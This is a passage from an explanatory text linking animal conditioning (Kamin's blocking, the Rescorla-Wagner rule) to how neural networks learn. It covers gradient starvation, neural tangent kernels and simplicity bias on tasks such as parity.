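Every trial ended with a shock. The rats in the first and second rows both had eight pairings of the light with shock, but those in the second row feared the light no more than the rats in the third row, which had never encountered it before the test. Kamin called this blocking. The rats in the last row had the same trials as those in the second, but in the opposite order, and they did learn to fear the light. They feared it less than the rats in the first row did, and Kamin attributed this difference to the four extra days before their test. He also found blocking when he swapped the light and the noise.

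Kamin first proposed that the noise held the rats' attention so that they never noticed the light, but his own data ruled this out. In 153 rats trained on the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 when the light was first added, before the shock on that trial. The light had disturbed them, so they must have noticed it. They also learned a little about it. When Kamin later trained rats on the light alone, the median ratio was 0.28 for those that had already been shown it with the noise, whether once or eight times, and 0.38 for those that had never been shown it. All the learning had apparently happened on the first joint trial.

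Kamin concluded that animals learn about a cue only when the consequence surprises them. A shock doesn't surprise a rat that already expects it after the noise, so the rat learns nothing about the added light. He tested this by making the shock four times as strong when he introduced the light. Blocking largely disappeared (ratio 0.14). The strong shock alone did not explain this, because rats that received it from the beginning still showed blocking (ratio 0.36).

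Kamin came to see overshadowing as a kind of blocking. He suggested that rats learn about the stronger cue sooner, and that this then blocks learning about the weaker one.

*Selectivity in associative learning*, a review, cites many replications of blocking, including in taste aversion, spatial learning and people's judgements of cause. But blocking does not appear under all conditions. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* reports that, in mice, a visual cue needed prolonged training before it would block another, even though the mice's response to it might already have reached full strength. Response strength is therefore an imperfect guide to how much an animal has learned.

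### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea about surprise into a formula, which they published in 1972. On each trial, the strength of the association between cue *i* and the consequence changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ × β × (λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the current strength of the association, and αᵢ is the cue's salience, which sets how quickly animals learn about it. β is a learning rate that depends on the consequence. λ is the maximum strength the consequence can support, which is higher for a stronger shock. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on that trial, so λ − ΣV measures surprise, the difference between what happened and what the cues together predicted. Cues compete because this same difference determines how much each cue's strength changes.

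Suppose two cues always appear together, with saliences of 0.5 and 0.1, and that β and λ are both 1.

| After trial | Strong cue | Weak cue | Remaining surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.156 | 0.064 |
| many | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

The strong cue gains five times as much as the weak one on every trial, so it ends with 0.5/0.6 of λ, or 0.83, and the weak cue ends with 0.17. More training would not help the weak cue, because no surprise is left. Trained alone, it would have reached 0.90 after 22 trials and kept rising towards 1. This reduction in what a cue gains when it is trained with a stronger one is called overshadowing.

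Blocking follows from the same arithmetic. If the first cue has already reached λ, the bracket is zero when the second cue arrives, and the second cue gains nothing. If training on the first cue stops early, at 0.8, the two cues share the remaining 0.2, and Kamin did find partial blocking when he cut the rats' first stage short. A stronger shock raises λ and creates new surprise. The rule also fits his finding that removing the fear of the first cue prevented blocking if he did it before the joint trials, but not if he did it afterwards.

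Some of Kamin's results are harder to explain with the rule. When the shock was four times as strong throughout, the light no longer overshadowed the quiet noise, and rats stopped pressing in response to either cue. Kamin thought that the rats now learned about both cues too quickly for one to get ahead. Under the rule, the speed of learning doesn't affect the final shares. But a larger λ could make even a 17% share frightening enough to stop a rat from pressing, and because the ratio cannot go below zero, it would not show any remaining difference between the cues. The effect of an extra shock five seconds after the usual one is harder to explain. It eliminated blocking, yet rats trained with it from the start learned no faster than other rats, so it did not seem to act like a stronger shock.

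Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) reviewed the successes and failures of the Rescorla-Wagner rule in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. The rule's rivals have not clearly done better. In *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, Siegel and Allan (1996) quote Miller and colleagues' verdict that newer models are very complex, fail at least as often, or both.

### The same rule in a network

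Consider the smallest possible network, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The x values say how large each input is, and an absent input is zero. If the correct output is λ, a standard measure of error is ½(λ − output)². Its slope for weight *i* is −xᵢ(λ − output), so gradient descent with step size η changes the weight by ηxᵢ(λ − output). To compare this with conditioning, write Vᵢ for the input's contribution to the output, wᵢxᵢ. Each step changes it by

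ΔVᵢ = η × xᵢ² × (λ − ΣV)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with η in place of β and the square of the input's size in place of salience. Siegel and Allan credit a 1981 paper by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with showing the equivalence. Engineers had been using the same procedure, which they called the delta rule.

In 1988, Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower asked people to diagnose imaginary patients from their symptoms. Patients with one particular symptom were equally likely to have a common disease or a rare one, but participants chose the rare disease more often. A small network trained with the delta rule made the same mistake.

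An input's salience is the square of its size, which matters when two inputs are redundant, meaning that either alone is enough to give the right answer. If one has size 3 and the other size 1, their saliences are 9 and 1. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent stops at weights of 0.3 and 0.1, where the inputs contribute 0.9 and 0.1 of the target. A threefold difference in size therefore produces a ninefold difference in influence. If the inputs later disagree, so that the large one indicates +1 and the small one −1, the output is 0.8, even though both were equally reliable in training.

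The exact shares depend on the optimizer, the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes. Some popular optimizers rescale the slopes so that every weight moves at about the same speed. Both weights would then stop near 0.25, and the shares would be 75% and 25%. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares several optimizers on tasks where a simple cue competes with a rule that combines inputs, and separates the effects common to all of them from those that depend on the optimizer.

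The training data can also determine how much each input contributes to the output. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that networks like this small one were relatively unbiased towards the larger of two features. Their result is compatible with the 90% and 10% shares because their features were imperfect and sometimes disagreed during training, which penalises a network for weighting them wrongly. Two inputs that never disagree provide no such correction. Their mathematical measure of bias is also different. It is based on whether rescaling a feature changes the pattern of the network's predictions, and it can show no change even when one input supplies nine tenths of the output.

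### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

Networks that recognise pictures or play games have many layers, and their output is not a weighted sum of their inputs. If the layers are very wide, however, each weight needs to change only slightly during training, and the output changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights. The network then behaves like a linear model with one input for each weight, where the value of each input is the slope of the output with respect to that weight.

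In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the main tool for studying this case, the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′). For each weight, the kernel multiplies the output's slope at x by its slope at x′, then adds up the products. It measures how much a training step on x′ will move the output for x. In the small network above, the kernel for the two inputs together is 9 + 1 = 10, and the larger input supplies 9 of that.

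With several training examples, the kernel becomes a table with one row and one column per example. Mathematicians can break such a table down into eigenvectors, which here are patterns of error across the examples. An error that follows one of these patterns shrinks during training without changing its shape, at a speed set by a number called the eigenvalue, κ. After t steps of gradient descent on the squared error, the fraction of component k that remains is

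(1 − ηκₖ)ᵗ

If the learning rate η is 0.05, a component with an eigenvalue of 10 loses half its error at every step and is more than 90% learned after four steps. A component with an eigenvalue of 1 loses 5% of its error per step and takes 45 steps to reach 90%. Since the kernel of a very wide network hardly changes during training, the network's design and the training examples set these speeds almost from the start.

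A component is a pattern in the target and need not match any cue. Two cues that always appear together belong to the same component and divide it between them, as in overshadowing. If the cues vary independently and the target depends on both, they belong to separate components. The network then learns about the larger cue sooner, but it learns about the smaller one in full if training goes on long enough. So with squared error, the network learns about independent cues at different speeds, but the cues do not compete.

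### Gradient starvation

Most classification networks use cross-entropy rather than squared error. For two classes, this loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m measures how strongly the output favours the correct class. Each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 / (1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, when the network is undecided, and about 0.018, or 28 times smaller, at a margin of 4. If one strong feature is enough to give most examples a large margin, those examples barely change the weights any further, and the network learns almost nothing else from them.

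The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses a simplified network whose examples all contain one feature and only sometimes contain a second. The frequent feature "starves" the rare one of gradient, so the network learns the rare one more slowly. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues gave a more general definition, in which feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger in the training data reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens in very wide networks trained on two classes with cross-entropy and a small penalty on large weights, when the two features overlap in the same examples and feature 1 is stronger.

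Their simplest demonstration used two interlocking groups of points on a plane that only a curved line could separate. A network with 500 hidden units learned the curve. When they shifted the groups apart just enough for a straight line to fit between them, the network used horizontal position almost exclusively, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard remedies for overfitting all failed to restore the curve.

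Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. This stops the network from growing ever more confident from one feature, so the training examples continue to influence what it learns. They tested it on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, while a network with the penalty scored 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned the colour, and it did as badly as the ordinary network when colour was the only cue, but it had also learned the shapes.

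This is good evidence that competition kept the first network from learning usable information, but weaker evidence that the network relied on the wrong feature. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong in training, so shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels, and colour was the better predictor. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues similarly criticise the theory's definition of strength for not separating how reliable a feature is from how easy it is to use. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test images to help choose the size of the penalty, which a developer usually could not do.

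They don't think starvation is always harmful. If the strong feature stays reliable after training, a network that ignores weaker ones has fewer ways to go wrong. They illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows stops making errors on the book, so it has no errors left to learn chess from, even though the book contains everything it would need.

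*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) finds similar competition among a network's own units. All the units receive the same remaining error, and those that happen to start out better aligned with the task change faster. As they improve, they shrink the error for the others, most of which stay close to where they began. Kernel theory doesn't cover this process because it keeps learning speeds fixed, whereas here an early advantage grows, as if a cue's salience rose with its success.

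*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) reports the same kind of competition between whole sources of information, in networks that combine images with other data. The gradient reaching the part of the network that processes images faded early because the dominant source had already reduced the shared error. Adding an error signal for the separate sources kept the image part learning. This is like giving each cue its own error term in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so that its progress no longer depends on the other cues.

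The term is sometimes used more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that gradient starvation makes transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn about meaning more slowly than about grammar. It approximates the error as a simple bowl that is steeper in the directions that matter for grammar. In such a bowl, learning proceeds along each direction at its own rate, regardless of progress in the others. The argument can therefore explain why transformers learn about meaning later, but it doesn't show that learning grammar slows this down.

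Reinforcement learning depends on surprise in a similar way. In the formula for updating an agent's weights, A measures how much better things went than expected, and it approaches zero once the agent reliably makes good moves. Brown and Young trained a maze agent on red diamonds and then on red crosses, which is close to Kamin's design, with red as the noise and the cross as the light. The agent put a low value on crosses, which was typical of agents whose two training objects shared a feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. They later predicted such preferences with latent policy gradients, a model inspired by Rescorla's that gives each feature its own learning rate.

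### Why these rules cannot reverse a ranking

Networks match animals well on overshadowing and blocking, but not on Garcia and Koelling's result, in which rats learned more about taste when illness followed and more about light and noise when shock followed. Domjan considers this a more serious challenge to general laws of learning than taste aversions that form over long delays, because theorists can treat the long delays as an exception. The argument below is derived from the rules already given, not from the conditioning literature.

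The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same limit as the simpler formula V = s × u. Suppose that a taste and a light appear together and that neither has any strength at first. On each trial, the gains of the two cues are

ΔV(taste) / ΔV(light) = α(taste) / α(light)

β and the bracket have cancelled out, and they were the only terms that depended on the consequence. If taste has the higher salience, it is ahead after every trial, whether the rat is ill or shocked. Training the cues separately does not help. After n trials, a cue on its own has a strength of λ(1 − (1 − αβ)ⁿ), which, with αβ below 1, is larger for the more salient cue under any consequence. The rule could produce a crossover only if the rat began with some associations already in place.

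A network with random starting weights has the same limit. Suppose it has one output that predicts illness and another that predicts shock. The starting weights of both outputs come from the same distribution, and the training procedure treats the two alike. We train many copies on taste and light followed by illness, and many others on the same cues followed by an equally large shock signal. The two experiments differ only in the names of the outputs, which the training doesn't use, so the average result must be the same in both. If taste ends up with an average of 90% of the influence over the illness output, it also ends up with an average of 90% over the shock output. To match Garcia and Koelling's rats, taste would need something like 90% of the influence over the illness output and 10% over the shock output.

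This argument doesn't require a linear network, a particular depth or a particular measure of error. Individual networks can still deviate from the average, since a narrow one may happen to start with better connections from taste to illness and from light to shock. In a very wide network, these chance differences average out. Both outputs then have the same kernel, and learning about one doesn't affect the other. With squared error and outputs that start near zero, a larger shock signal only scales up what the network learns, so the ranking stays the same even when the consequences differ in strength.

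A crossover requires the outputs to differ in how they relate to the cues, and the network's architecture can create that difference. If an engineer makes the connections from taste to illness and from light to shock three times as strong as the other two, and trains only the weights that follow them, taste's share becomes 90% for illness and 10% for shock, while light's becomes 10% for illness and 90% for shock. The engineer has set by hand the term b(cue, consequence) from the discussion of Garcia and Koelling's table. Rats may have inherited something comparable.

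Earlier training can have the same effect, even in a network that initially treated its outputs alike. Suppose it has left two hidden units that respond to tastes, with weights of +3 and −3 to the illness output and 0 to the shock output. Their effects cancel, so a new taste does not yet predict illness. But gradient descent changes the weights into a unit in proportion to the weights out of it. If the taste has size 1 and both incoming weights are 1, the kernel for taste is 1² + 1² + 3² + 3² = 20 at the illness output and only 1² + 1² = 2 at the shock output. If two other units respond to lights in the same way, but connect to shock instead of illness, the kernel values for light are reversed. When a taste and a light are presented together, the taste therefore receives 20/22, or 91%, of the first step of learning if illness follows, but only 9% if shock follows.

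Networks could therefore become selective through repeated experience, as Testa suggested rats do over thousands of meals, whether or not that explanation is right for rats. A network with a single layer of weights could not become selective this way, because earlier training would change only what it already predicts, not how fast it learns.

The limit is even tighter for an agent that starts from random weights, because it receives reward as a single number. That number carries no information about the kind of reward, so the agent cannot connect shapes more readily with one kind of reward and colours more readily with another. It might still favour shape in one task and colour in another if the tasks require different behaviour, because swapping the output labels would not turn one task into the other. An agent that has already had other training lacks this symmetry between outputs from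 the start, and the cue it learns most easily may depend on what the new training rewards.

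## Why neural networks favour simple functions

In the examples of cue competition, each cue was a single input, and the larger or more salient one won. Most rules that a network could learn combine many inputs, so something other than size must make some of them easier to learn than others. One reason is that networks tend to fit their training data with functions that are simple by some measure. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and it has two sources. One is the network's design, which makes simple functions so common among the possible weight settings that even random weights usually produce one. The other is gradient descent, which fits some parts of a function before others. Both affect a trained network, and many studies don't separate them.

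### What random weights produce

The clearest evidence about network design comes from functions small enough to count. A Boolean function takes a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. There are 2⁷ = 128 strings of seven bits, so a function of seven bits is a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If random weights produced all of them equally often, the same function would almost never appear twice.

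Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights up to ten billion times for a small network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 units and one output. They recorded the function that each draw produced, without any training. Some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the function at rank r was close to

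P = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸)

so the most common one turned up about once in every 89 draws. If this pattern continues down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can show only the first ten or so of these, and the rest is extrapolation.

The common functions were all simple. The ideal measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the function's list of answers. No method can compute K for every list, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads through a list and counts the new patterns it meets. The list 010101… contains very few, while a list made by tossing a coin keeps producing more. The results fitted a bound from earlier work on other systems:

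P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. The constants a and b depend on the network and on how K is estimated, but not on f. If a is 1 and b is 0, a function with a K of 20 has a probability of at most about one in a million, and one with a K of 40 has a probability of at most about one in a trillion.

The bound applies to many maps from random inputs to outputs, provided the map has a short description, is nonlinear, and sends many inputs to the same output. Here the map is the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. Simple functions are common because many settings of the weights produce them. For example, if the final constant added to the network's output is large enough, the network outputs 1 for every input, whatever its other weights are. A complicated function requires many weights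 to have the right values at once.

Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the theory proves that any bias in a map will be towards simple outputs, but not that a given map is biased. They needed the experiment to show that networks have such a bias. The bound is also only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a function can have a very short description and still be rare.

### How strong the bias has to be

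The number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit its data would therefore almost certainly pick a complicated one, and its answers on new inputs would be no better than guesses. If P(f), the probability that random weights produce the function f, halves with every extra bit, this cancels the growth in the number of functions, and random weights are about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. A slightly weaker bias is far less useful. If P(f) halves only with every second bit, functions with a complexity of 100 bits are together about a trillion times as likely as functions with a complexity of 20 bits.

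Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by changing the strength of the bias towards simple functions. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes the total through a fixed curve, its activation function. The most common curve, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and constant by ten makes its output ten times larger but doesn't change the shape. Mingard and colleagues instead used tanh, an S-shaped curve which becomes almost a sudden step when the weights are large. Over ten layers, these steps produce very irregular functions.

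With a spread of 1 in the random weights, the network was about equally likely to produce functions at each level of complexity, as if the two effects had cancelled. With a spread of 8, it mostly produced complicated functions because there were so many of them, even though each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than the network with a spread of 8. The first network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the second usually learned one more complicated than the target. Both did badly on very complicated targets.

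This is better evidence that favouring simple functions causes networks to generalise well, because earlier studies could only observe that networks do both. However, changing the starting weights could also affect the course of training. Even so, the group predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying how often random weights produce functions of each complexity by how well the best of those functions fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends for three targets and several sizes of training set. Gradient descent seems to find functions roughly in proportion to how common they are among the weight settings that fit the data.

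Larger networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits showed a similar pattern, although they can compute too many functions to count. Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all, and treat the differences between networks that already generalise well as a separate question. The choice between "go to red" and "go to crosses" may fall under the second question, since both rules are simple compared with nearly everything else the maze network could compute.

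### What gradient descent learns first

Networks also tend to learn simpler patterns earlier in training. If the target curve is the sum of a slow wave and a fast wave of the same height, a standard network learns the slow wave first and the fast one much later, because slowly varying patterns usually have larger eigenvalues. This tendency is called spectral bias. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar order in classifiers, which first learned what a linear model could learn and retained it as they learned more complicated functions.

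For functions of separate inputs, a low-order statistic is the equivalent of a slow wave. A first-order statistic is the correlation between one input and the label, a second-order statistic involves two inputs, and so on. Networks usually learn the low orders first. The hardest functions for them are those with no low-order statistics. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

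With each bit written as +1 or −1, parity is simply the product of the inputs. For three bits:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y = x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the four rows where x₁ is +1, y is +1 twice and −1 twice. The same is true in the four rows where x₁ is −1, so x₁ alone gives no information about y, and neither does x₂ or x₃. Pairs don't help either. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals y in exactly half of the rows, which is no better than chance.

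In a network with a single layer of weights, all starting at zero, the slope of the loss for weight *i* is minus the average of xᵢy. This average is zero for all three inputs, so gradient descent never moves the weights.

A network with hidden units can do better, because a unit can respond to a combination of inputs. For example, a unit that is active only when all three inputs are +1 is slightly correlated with parity. But this correlation shrinks quickly as the number of relevant inputs grows. With 20 inputs, such a unit would be active for only about one in a million input strings. If the parity depends on 10 of the 20 inputs, there are 184,756 possible sets of 10, and even a network that has found nine of the right inputs and one wrong one scores no better than chance.

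*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews what is known about networks and parity. Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary networks can learn parities of a few inputs, but the error stays flat for a long time before dropping suddenly. During the flat period, the network slowly builds up a small internal advantage for the right inputs. Abbe and colleagues traced the difficulty to a lack of simpler terms that the network could learn first. A target such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product as a three-input parity, but it is much easier because the network can learn x₁ first and then build on it one input at a time.

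The difficulty also depends on the data. Suppose each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, so that its average is 0.5. The average of x₁y, which equals the average of x₂x₃, is then 0.25, so gradient descent has a useful direction from the first step. For an input that doesn't affect the parity, the average of its product with y is only about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish it from the relevant inputs. Daniely and Malach proved in 2020 that networks can learn parities from uneven inputs like these.

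### Parity in two kinds of network

Paren's own experiments compare two network designs on parity. In a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A transformer reads its input as a sequence, and each position can draw on information from the others. The label in each task was the parity of a secret half of the input bits, and the task was harder with longer strings.

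With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, both the perceptron and the transformer reliably learned the parity for strings of up to 16 bits. There are 65,536 strings of that length, so the networks classified the rest correctly after training on at most an eighth of them. Both could instead have memorised the examples and performed at chance on the other strings. With about ten times as many examples, the perceptron learned the parity for 22-bit strings, but the transformer got worse. When every example was new, the transformer failed on strings longer than 10 bits.

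Its results for 18-bit strings show why. In the last two columns, the number of steps rose in proportion to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
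| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training set and did not generalise. With 80,000 examples, it could not even fit the training set in 10,000 steps, but it learned the parity perfectly in 100,000. More varied data slowed the transformer down, but it could still learn the parity. Adding steps did not fully remove the slowdown. On 22-bit strings, the transformer fitted 90.4% of 24,000 training examples but only 77.1% of 240,000, despite ten times as many steps.

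Paren also made some labels wrong at random. The transformer handled wrong labels better than the perceptron did but handled long strings worse, and larger training sets widened both differences. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The result on wrong labels fits this explanation well, since memorising wrong labels requires a complicated function. The result on long strings is more ambiguous, because in many of the failures the transformer did not fit the data in time. Those failures show that it finds parity slowly, but not which function it would favour among several that fit.

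The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two designs. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptron. It also used a lower learning rate and several safeguards against memorisation that the perceptron lacked. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed on some strings and fail on others, and interprets the results as reflecting the designs together with these size and training choices.

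### Transformers and noisy inputs

Simplicity bias can also lead a network to the wrong function when the errors are in the inputs instead of the labels. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained networks on strings in which each bit was flipped with probability p, but the label still came from the original string. They then tested the networks on clean strings to see whether they had learned the true function.

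The main measure of simplicity in these experiments is sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that change the function's output when flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, a function that copies one input bit has a sensitivity of 1, and parity on n bits has a sensitivity of n, the highest possible.

The AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, shows the problem. Its sensitivity is 1. Suppose the probability p of each bit flipping is 0.3 and the network receives 11. The chance that neither bit has flipped is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the true answer is slightly more likely to be 0 than 1. The best guess for every noisy string is therefore 0. Always answering 0 is right 75% of the time on noisy strings, compared with 74.5% for computing AND, but on clean strings it is wrong whenever both bits are 1.

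Peters and colleagues proved that noise usually has this effect. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2. If n is large, the best predictor for its noisy version has an average sensitivity of about

(n/π) × arccos[2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)]

which for p = 0.3 is about 0.24n, or roughly half as much. In experiments with 3,200 random functions, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but they generally failed to learn the true function when the best noisy predictor was much simpler. This alone does not show a bias, because any learner that minimises its error on noisy data will move towards the best noisy predictor.

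To isolate the bias, the group built a function whose best noisy predictor was much less sensitive than the function itself but hardly more accurate on noisy data. A learner without a bias could have learned either, but the transformers learned the simpler one. LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, also failed to learn the true function, but they memorised their training data instead. When the group rewarded sensitivity during training, some transformers learned the true function. This worked only if the reward was about the right size, and it didn't work on another task where the simpler function was clearly more accurate on noisy data.

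Parity is an exception, although it is hard to learn. The parity of a noisy string is always more likely to be right than wrong, so parity itself is the best predictor from noisy input. The same is true of the majority of an odd number of bits. On majority tasks with moderate noise, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Many studies of noise had used parity or majority, so they could have missed the failures on other functions. Those failures occur mainly with a lot of noise. When fewer than about one bit in ten was flipped, the true function was usually still the best predictor.

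### Measures that disagree

The word "simple" means different things in these experiments. Mingard and colleagues mean a short description, Peters and colleagues mean low sensitivity, and in studies of spectral bias the word refers to low frequencies. In 2020, Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary a network has to draw between two classes. Paren expects such measures to agree closely on most functions, but they disagree sharply on parity.

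| Function of seven bits | Shortest description | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last bit | very short | 1 |
| Parity of all seven bits | very short | 7 |
| 128 answers from coin tosses | about 128 bits | about 3.5 |

Parity is much simpler than the list of coin tosses when measured by description length, but more complicated when measured by sensitivity. No function of seven bits is more sensitive than parity. Frequency gives the same ranking as sensitivity because a Boolean function's average frequency, with each term weighted by the square of its coefficient, equals its sensitivity. The frequency of a term is the number of inputs it multiplies together.

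Paren's results suggest that both rankings matter, at different points. Networks take a long time to learn parity, as its high sensitivity would predict. But with enough data and time they do learn it, even though a less sensitive function with no pattern would fit the same examples. In this case, parity's short description seems to predict the outcome better than its sensitivity does.

Counting straight pieces can also rank functions differently from measuring their frequency. A thin stripe is bounded by just two straight lines, but the network's output has to rise and fall very quickly across it, which takes high frequencies. A large circle needs only a smoothly varying output, but its boundary is curved, so approximating it with straight pieces takes many of them.

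Another candidate, entropy, is highest when a function gives the answers 0 and 1 equally often. It is too crude to describe the bias, because a very simple function can have maximum entropy. For example, "copy the last bit" gives the answers 0101…. An earlier version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) cites evidence that among functions with the same entropy, random networks still favour those with regular patterns of answers like this one.

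In large networks, measures of simplicity bias can disagree about whether a change had any effect. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) point out in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that a network can look sensitive just because its outputs are large. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, and gradually made its activation functions smoother, which should strengthen the bias towards simple functions. In one version of the model, a standard sensitivity measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. Their own measure, which divides the model's sensitivity to broad patterns in the image by its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

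### A bias that designers can change

Much of the work on simplicity bias has used ReLU networks or similar designs. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared many designs with random weights. It plotted each network's output as a greyscale image, with one of the network's two inputs on each axis. ReLU networks produced smooth shading whatever the size of their weights. Networks with tanh or sine activations produced busier patterns when they had larger weights or more layers.

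Other components also affected how simple the functions were. Two common ones, layer normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network) and residual connections (which let signals skip a layer), kept functions simple. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do, made functions more complicated. Adding units to each layer made no difference. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly repetitive text, and changing its activation function changed how repetitive the text was.

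The group also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like television static, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless on new inputs. This is good evidence that gradient descent alone doesn't make networks generalise. In another test, they started a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complicated function, and training still didn't lead to a complicated solution.

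The same differences appeared after training. In one task, a network had to add several whole numbers and decide where the total fell in a repeating cycle. A ReLU network fit the training data whatever the length of the cycle, but it gave the right answers on new inputs only when the cycle was long. Some networks with other activation functions solved the task for short cycles too, provided the inputs to those functions had the right scale. In another task, a coloured band and a handwritten digit both indicated the answer. Networks biased towards low complexity learned the colour, while networks with an intermediate bias learned more about the digit.

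In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search to choose the activation function. The search repeatedly trained new networks on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and adjusted the function to improve the results. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that was already widely used. Engineers had apparently found a nearly ideal bias for these tasks by trial and error.

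On other tasks, the search found different curves. Decision trees, an older method, often do better than simple networks on tables of data, and the search closed this gap by producing functions with sharper steps. For addition that wraps around after 27, it found a wavy curve similar to a sine, and the network learned about ten times as fast as with ReLU. A single curve shared by 22 such arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

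Another experiment tested more directly which of two rules a network learns. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either was enough to determine the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With the same data and training procedure, networks with one learned activation function used the photograph much more, and networks with another favoured the digit. This method requires knowing in advance which part of the image the network should use, because each activation function was selected by testing it on images where only that part was informative. The networks also still came to rely mainly on the digit if training went on long enough, so the activation function isn't the only influence on which rule a network learns.

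There is no single best strength for the bias either. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, versions of CLIP with a stronger bias did better on images unlike those in their training data, while versions with a weaker bias did better against adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake.

### Simple for which learner

A claim that a goal is simple is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the learner. Kolmogorov complexity likewise depends on the programming language, since it is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This hardly matters for very long programs, but it can easily reverse which of two short rules counts as simpler. Similarly, wrap-around addition is hard for a ReLU network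 but fairly easy for a network with periodic activations.

It is easy to guess wrongly which goal an agent will favour. Brown and Young's maze agents tended to favour shape over colour, even though "go to red" is the simpler rule if simplicity is measured by the number of inputs a rule needs. A single pixel can show that an object is red, while recognising a cross takes several pixels in a particular arrangement. The network may compute shapes easily, or something other than simplicity may have decided the outcome. An English description of the two goals isn't enough to tell which.

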